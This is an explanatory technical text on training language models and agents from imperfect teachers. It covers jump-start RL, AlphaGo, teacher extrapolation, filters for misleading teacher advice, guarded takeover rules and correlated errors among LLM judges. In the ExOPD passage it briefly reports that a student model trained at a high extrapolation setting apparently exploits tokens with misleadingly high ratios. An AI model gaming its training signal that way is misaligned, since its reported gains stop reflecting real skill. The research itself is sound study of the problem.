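In jump-start training, the reference plays the opening of each attempt and the learner plays the rest. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) starts with an opening that covers almost the whole task. The opening is shortened each time the two policies together perform well enough, until the learner acts alone.

Letting the reference act first and gradually withdrawing it helps most when rewards are hard to find by chance. Random guessing opens a lock with 20 binary settings about once in a million attempts. If the reference sets the first 19, the learner has an even chance of getting the last one right. Once it has learned that setting, the reference sets only the first 18 and the learner works on the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. Uchendu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable reference, the number of attempts needed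 grows only polynomially with the length of the task, while simple random exploration can need exponentially many. More sophisticated exploration can also avoid exponential growth, but it is hard to use with neural networks.

A suitable reference has to reach the situations that the best policy would reach, but it doesn't have to act correctly in them. A reference that goes through door B and then makes a mistake is good enough, because the learner can take over in the room behind it, find the action that gives a reward of 10, and later compare that with door A. A reference that always takes door A would never bring the learner to that room.

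In experiments with simulated robots, jump-start training clearly outperformed earlier methods, especially when there was little data. Simply copying the reference into the learner worked badly with methods that choose actions by estimated value, because the value estimates were still untrained at the start and learning from them destroyed the good policy.

### Withdrawing help from language models

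*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models. The reference finishes the attempts for a set number of rounds, and then the learner does, whereas LOLS chooses between them at random. In the two-door example, the learner would choose A during the first stage and could discover B only in the second.

Even a weaker model can help at the start if it makes different attempts. S2L-PO, a comparison method in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), mixes a smaller model's solutions with the learner's own and steadily reduces the smaller model's share to zero over the first half of training. The original method favours a small model without further training because its attempts vary more. The rewards still determine which attempts the learner reinforces.

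Developers can also limit help to the steps where the learner gets stuck. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the learner gets each of nine steps right 90% of the time but the tenth only once in a thousand attempts. Alone, it solves the problem about once in 2,600 attempts. If an expert supplies only the difficult step, the learner succeeds 39% of the time and gets useful rewards for the other nine. It still has to learn the difficult step, either by imitating the expert or by trying it later without help.

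### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go offers a well-known comparison between starting from human play and starting from scratch. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) took the first approach in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win if the improved copy finished the game for both sides, a value estimate of the kind described above.

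The finished program, AlphaGo, used the original imitator to suggest moves and the improved copy to estimate values, because each worked better in that role. The imitator was probably better at suggesting moves because people consider a wider range of good moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that its developers said a human would have chosen only once in 10,000 times. The imitator gave the move a very low probability, but the search and the value estimates favoured it.

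AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day, so closer agreement with human players didn't mean stronger play.

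The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it used much the same learning method but started from human games and hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. So human play wasn't necessary, and may have held Master back. But few tasks offer as good an independent check as Go, which has exact rules, a clear winner and games that are easy to simulate. AlphaGo Zero played millions of them.

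### Going further in the teacher's direction

Extrapolation tries to surpass a teacher without checking individual answers during distillation. If training turned a base model into a better teacher, a further step in the same direction might produce something better still. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, call this method ExOPD. The policy it aims for is

π(a) ∝ teacher(a) · ( teacher(a) / base(a) )^(λ − 1).

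With λ = 1, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. With λ above 1, actions that are more likely under the teacher than under the base model become more likely still. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives a per-token form, in which each token gets its usual grade plus (λ − 1) · ln(teacher / base).

Suppose the four-action reference is a teacher that came from one of two base models. With λ = 1.25, the results are:

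| Policy | usual | faulty | rare | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| base model 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| extrapolated from base model 1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| base model 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| extrapolated from base model 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.30 |

The first teacher had partly unlearned the faulty action, so extrapolation continues the improvement. The second had become more likely to take it, and extrapolation makes that worse. Both teachers had become less likely to take the rare action, and the student becomes even less likely to take it.

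Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verified answers to train teachers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then distilled them back into the original model. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the average score was 46.0% for the teacher, 46.5% for ordinary distillation and 48.0% for ExOPD with λ = 1.25. On programming, the corresponding scores were 61.2%, 60.8% and 62.1%. ExOPD reached its mathematics score in 50 steps, whereas another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%.

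These gains are small, and Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after trying several values on the same tests. The same value also helped when they merged both teachers into one student and when the teacher was much larger. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 23.1% with ordinary distillation and 25.4% with ExOPD, still far below its 30-billion-parameter teacher's 59.7%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, and the student's answers grew longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose ratio is misleadingly high. ErrOPD found that extrapolation can amplify a teacher's error in the same way.

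The choice of base model matters too. If the teacher is larger than the student, comparing it with the student's starting point mixes the effects of the teacher's training with the effects of its size. Using the teacher's earlier version as the base gave better results, but developers don't always have access to it.

### Borrowing a direction from smaller models

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the difference between two small models to a larger one. Their method, W2S-OPD, builds an artificial teacher:

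teacher(a) ∝ base(a) · ( better(a) / worse(a) )^α

The base is the large student before this training, and α controls the step size. In the main experiment, the better model was a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, the worse one was the same model before reinforcement learning, and the student had 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| small model before reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 54.8% |
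| small model after reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| student before distillation | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| student after ordinary distillation | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| student after W2S-OPD | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The student surpassed the small expert in mathematics but not in programming. Yu and colleagues also tried two small models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Both were weaker than the student, but using the difference between them raised the student's mathematics score from 17.0% to 23.0% and its programming score from 57.6% to 58.8%. In a third version, they compared one small model's predictions after a correct hint and after a wrong one, which raised each score by just over a point. In the main experiment, the student did worse than with ordinary distillation when α was too small, and its scores fell on most tests when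 α was too large.

The method assumes that the difference between the small models is an improvement and that it suits the larger model. If so, it has an advantage over copying the small expert, because errors the small models share cancel out. Suppose the student makes a certain error 20% of the time and both small models make it 30% of the time. With α = 1, the artificial teacher also makes it 20% of the time, whereas ordinary distillation would pull the student towards 30%. But if reinforcement learning raised the small model's error rate from 10% to 30%, the artificial teacher would make the error 49% of the time, more often than any of the three models it combines.

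## Finding where the reference should not be followed

A reference policy's outputs do not show where its blind spots are, and its confidence may be as high there as anywhere else. Developers therefore need another source of information to know where to ignore the reference, and each source that researchers have tried misses some kinds of error.

### Whether the attempt succeeded

A verified wrong answer shows that something went wrong in an attempt, so it seems a natural place to look for bad advice from the teacher. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) compared such outcomes with the teacher's token-by-token judgements. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student made 1,024 attempts at mathematics problems, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher graded every token. The paper counted the two models as agreeing on a token if the teacher's probability for it was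 between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's. The table divides up all the tokens.

| | In right attempts | In wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| models agree | 24.6% | 67.8% |
| models disagree | 1.6% | 6.0% |

About two-thirds of all tokens were ones where the student agreed with the teacher but the attempt failed, and 73% of the tokens where they agreed were in failed attempts. These figures mostly reflect how often the student failed. It got only 36% of its attempts right, and its wrong solutions were longer, so 74% of all tokens were in failed attempts. Agreement with the teacher is therefore almost no help in predicting whether an attempt will succeed.

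The teacher's inability to solve the problems doesn't fully explain this. Ma repeated the test using only problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts. The student got 87% of its attempts right, but the student and teacher still agreed on 93% of the tokens in the failed ones. Most of those tokens are probably harmless, since a single wrong step can be enough to spoil an answer. In one solution that reached 16 instead of 14, the models agreed on 94% of the 2,666 tokens.

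Ma also compared ordinary distillation with two ways of using outcomes in training. One dropped the failed attempts, and the other also favoured right attempts over wrong ones at the same problem. Neither consistently reduced agreement on failed attempts, although Ma ran each method only twice.

An outcome applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which step was wrong. If the mistake is in step 4 of 10, steps 3 and 5 may both have high grades from the teacher, and a rule that uses only the grade and the outcome has to treat them alike. Ma suggests locating the error by labelling each step, aligning right and wrong attempts at the same problem, or having the teacher continue from each step. If the teacher usually reaches the right answer from the end of step 3 but rarely from the end of step 4, the mistake is probably in step 4. Ma didn't test these methods. Continuations would also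 be little help with a blind spot, because a teacher that can't solve the problem will fail from every step.

### Using outcomes to filter the teacher's advice

Outcomes can still show when to ignore the teacher. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) count an attempt as successful if its reward is above the average for its group. They keep the teacher's feedback on a successful attempt only if the teacher gives the whole attempt a higher probability than the student does, and on an unsuccessful attempt only if the teacher gives it a lower one. The student doesn't train on the other attempts.

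A learner that plays each action in the four-action example a quarter of the time earns 0.625 on average. The usual and faulty actions earn less than that, but the reference gives them higher probabilities than the learner does. The rare and absent actions earn more, but the reference gives them lower probabilities. The gate therefore discards the feedback on all four actions. The learner keeps its average of 0.625 instead of falling to the reference's 0.31, but it doesn't improve, because the reward only filters the reference's feedback.

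Akhondzadeh and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter model into one with 1.5 billion. Across six tests, the gated student averaged 46.9% and the ungated one 44.0%. When answers could be about eight times as long, the averages were 53.7% and 50.9%. But both students did worse on the instruction-following test than before distillation.

*DuoOPD* (2026) also uses the student's successes. If the student solves a problem and the teacher fails, the method gives every token of the student's answer the same positive weight, so the teacher can't reduce the weight of tokens it rates as unlikely. If only the teacher succeeds, the method shows the teacher its own correct solution while it grades the student's attempt, which may make it less likely to accept the student's mistake.

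As in training with a reward, a wrong answer that the check accepts still counts as a success.

### Advice that ignores the question

Another method looks for suspicious advice without knowing any right answers. A teacher may favour a stock phrase or a familiar pair of words whatever the question is. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Teachers Mislead*, try to remove such advice with a method called SA-OPD:

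1. For each token the student wrote, compute ln(student's probability / teacher's probability).
2. Remove the question, keep the student's text up to that point, and compute the same quantity again.
3. Find the tokens for which the two results are nearly equal and the first is large, whether positive or negative.
4. Leave those tokens out of training, up to a limit on how much of the total training signal may disappear.

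Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, so the first result is 2.3. If the second result is 2.2, the question made little difference, and SA-OPD drops the token. If the second is 0.4, the gap between the teacher and the student depends on the question, and SA-OPD keeps the token. It also keeps tokens with small results, because they barely affect the student.

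Jiang and colleagues tested SA-OPD on questions about images and on mathematics problems. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Understanding images | Reasoning about images | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| student before distillation | 46.5 | 55.2 | 12.4 |
| after ordinary distillation | 50.5 | 60.4 | 28.5 |
| after SA-OPD | 54.0 | 63.5 | 30.4 |
| teacher | 70.0 | 75.6 | 62.4 |

Both conditions in step 3 contributed to the gain. On a set of geometry problems, the student scored 67.2 without a filter and 67.6 when the researchers removed random tokens. It scored 69.8 when they removed only tokens with large results, 69.0 when they removed only tokens that barely depended on the question, and 72.2 when they combined the two conditions. The gains on image tasks may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried several settings on a counting test and reported the best score.

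In mathematics, the filter removed almost nothing after early training, but in the image tasks it kept removing tokens throughout. About 60% of a sample of those tokens were content words that had already appeared in the text. A teacher that predicts such a word from the earlier text may be making little use of the image.

The filter can't detect a wrong rule that uses the question. For example, a teacher that always expands b(cx + d) as bcx + d computes its wrong answer from b, c and d, so its advice depends on the question and passes the filter.

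The filter can also remove good advice. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.1, and both probabilities fall to a tenth of their original values when the question is removed. Both models depend heavily on the question, but the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, so the filter treats the advice as ungrounded. Jiang and colleagues tried measuring only the change in the teacher's probability, which avoids this problem, but the scores were slightly lower.

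### Letting the teacher step in only when it matters

The simplest rule for when a supervisor should take control is to step in whenever the learner departs from what the supervisor would do. Under this rule, if a cautious supervisor always stays behind a slow car, the learner can never overtake, even when overtaking is safe and faster.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare values instead of actions. With V and Q as in the previous section, so that the teacher finishes the run, the teacher takes over in situation s if

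V(s) − average of Q(s, a) over the learner's actions > ε.

In the four-action example, V is 0.31. With ε = 0.1, the teacher would stop a learner that always plays "faulty" but not one that always plays "absent". A rule based on matching actions would stop both, because neither learner gives enough probability to the teacher's usual action.

Steps that the teacher controls cost nothing relative to the teacher's own performance, and each step that the learner controls costs at most ε on average. Adding these up over a discounted run gives the guarantee

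value(teacher and learner together) ≥ value(teacher) − (1 − β)ε / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and β is the share of the two policies' total disagreement that occurs while the teacher is in control. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the pair loses at most 4 points relative to the teacher in a run that can earn up to 100. The guarantee covers only the pair during training, not the learner once it acts alone, and it assumes that the values are exact.

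In practice, Xue and colleagues use several neural networks to estimate the values from the teacher's runs. The teacher also takes over when the networks' estimates differ widely, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. In a driving simulator, the learner reached a similar level whether its teacher was strong, medium or weak. It surpassed the medium and weak teachers, while earlier methods stayed close to their level.

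The rule can still preserve a blind spot. In the two-door example, the teacher values door A at 5 and door B at 2, so the rule would stop a learner heading for B unless ε were at least 3.

As with the cliff road, the teacher's values can mislead a less skilled learner. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example with two routes to a solution.

| Route | Teacher chooses it | Teacher then succeeds | Student chooses it | Student then succeeds |
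|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The student succeeds 66% of the time. If it copies how often the teacher takes each route but not the teacher's skill at finishing them, its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24%.

### What agreement between two references is worth

Where no reward exists, developers can compare the reference policy with a second reference policy. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions. If their errors are identical, both are wrong on 10%. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate case, with an error correlation of 0.56.

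| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.56 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| both right | 81% | 86% | 90% |
| one right, one wrong | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| both wrong | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| error rate when they agree | 1.2% | 6.6% | 10% |
| share of one reference's errors that the other contradicts | 90% | 40% | 0% |

If the two references' errors are independent, the error rate falls from 10% overall to 1.2% on the questions where they agree. If their errors are identical, they agree on every question, so agreement provides no information. Agreement alone can't show whether the errors are independent or identical.

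Goel and colleagues therefore measure similarity as the agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement in the example is 82%, so the similarity is 0, 0.56 and 1 in the three columns. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer. Across 130 language models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

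*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that two models both got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or a basic design, and higher accuracy by itself had the same effect.

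The correlation of 0.56 in the table comes from more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

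n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

So the three judges, from three different companies, provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

The errors of these leading models correlated only weakly (about 0.07) with those of small open models. A weaker model could therefore flag errors that the strong ones share, but it would also raise many false alarms. If a judge with 92% accuracy and one with 66% made independent errors, they would disagree on about 37% of cases, and the stronger judge would be wrong in only one in seven of those disagreements.

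Adding models eventually stops helping. Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could be right on those. Chen would have expected only about 2% from the correlations between pairs of models, which suggests that pairwise measurements can understate how often a whole group fails together.

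*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on numerical estimates and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between their errors, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. It lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. Repeated answers from one model also shared that model's error on the question, so asking the model again couldn't remove it.

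Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two references give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate software. The developers found their first silently wrong translation when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, behaved differently on one unit of the program. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), how improbable an answer is under a second model can reveal errors better than the first model's own uncertainty. The comparison should use sampled answers, since greedy decoding can hide an error.

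Disagreement between references doesn't show which one is right, so someone still has to check the disputed cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so shared misconceptions often won the vote.

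### Asking for help

A learner can also ask a person, but people's time is limited, so the learner has to decide when to ask. In Walsh and colleagues (2011), the learner explores on its own and receives demonstrations only when it needs them. For instance, a robot can find out by trial how far it slides on a wet floor, but it might need someone to show it a long door code.

In dangerous tasks, trying things out may itself cause harm. Plaut and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for a learner that asks a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. The method of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, described earlier, likewise asks the demonstrator when the learner is uncertain. But the situations unfamiliar to the learner are not necessarily those where the reference is wrong. For example, a learner that has passed the same crossroads a hundred times has no reason to ask about it, even if roadworks closed the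 right-hand road this morning.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' 2018 work on blind spots addresses errors in situations that look familiar. It uses human feedback to train a second model that predicts where a policy is likely to have a blind spot. The system can use these predictions to decide when to hand over control.

The driving program that can't detect ambulances shows why such a map is hard to learn. Suppose there is an ambulance at a junction on 5% of visits, and the person corrects the program on those visits and lets it continue on the rest. Taking the majority label would mark the junction as safe. The map must preserve the rare corrections because they are the only evidence of the blind spot. If an unprevented error is 100 times as bad as asking for help, asking is worthwhile wherever a correction would be necessary more than 1% of the time, so the program should ask on every visit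 to this junction.

Corrections are better evidence of blind spots than demonstrations. A demonstration may differ from the program's action even though both are acceptable, so treating every difference as an error would identify too many blind spots. When a person makes a correction, they have seen what the program was about to do and rejected it.

Either way, the mentor must be able to recognise the error. A mentor who hasn't heard about the roadworks will also say "turn right" at the crossroads, so the map will show no blind spot there, and the learner would discover the mistake only by driving into the dead end.
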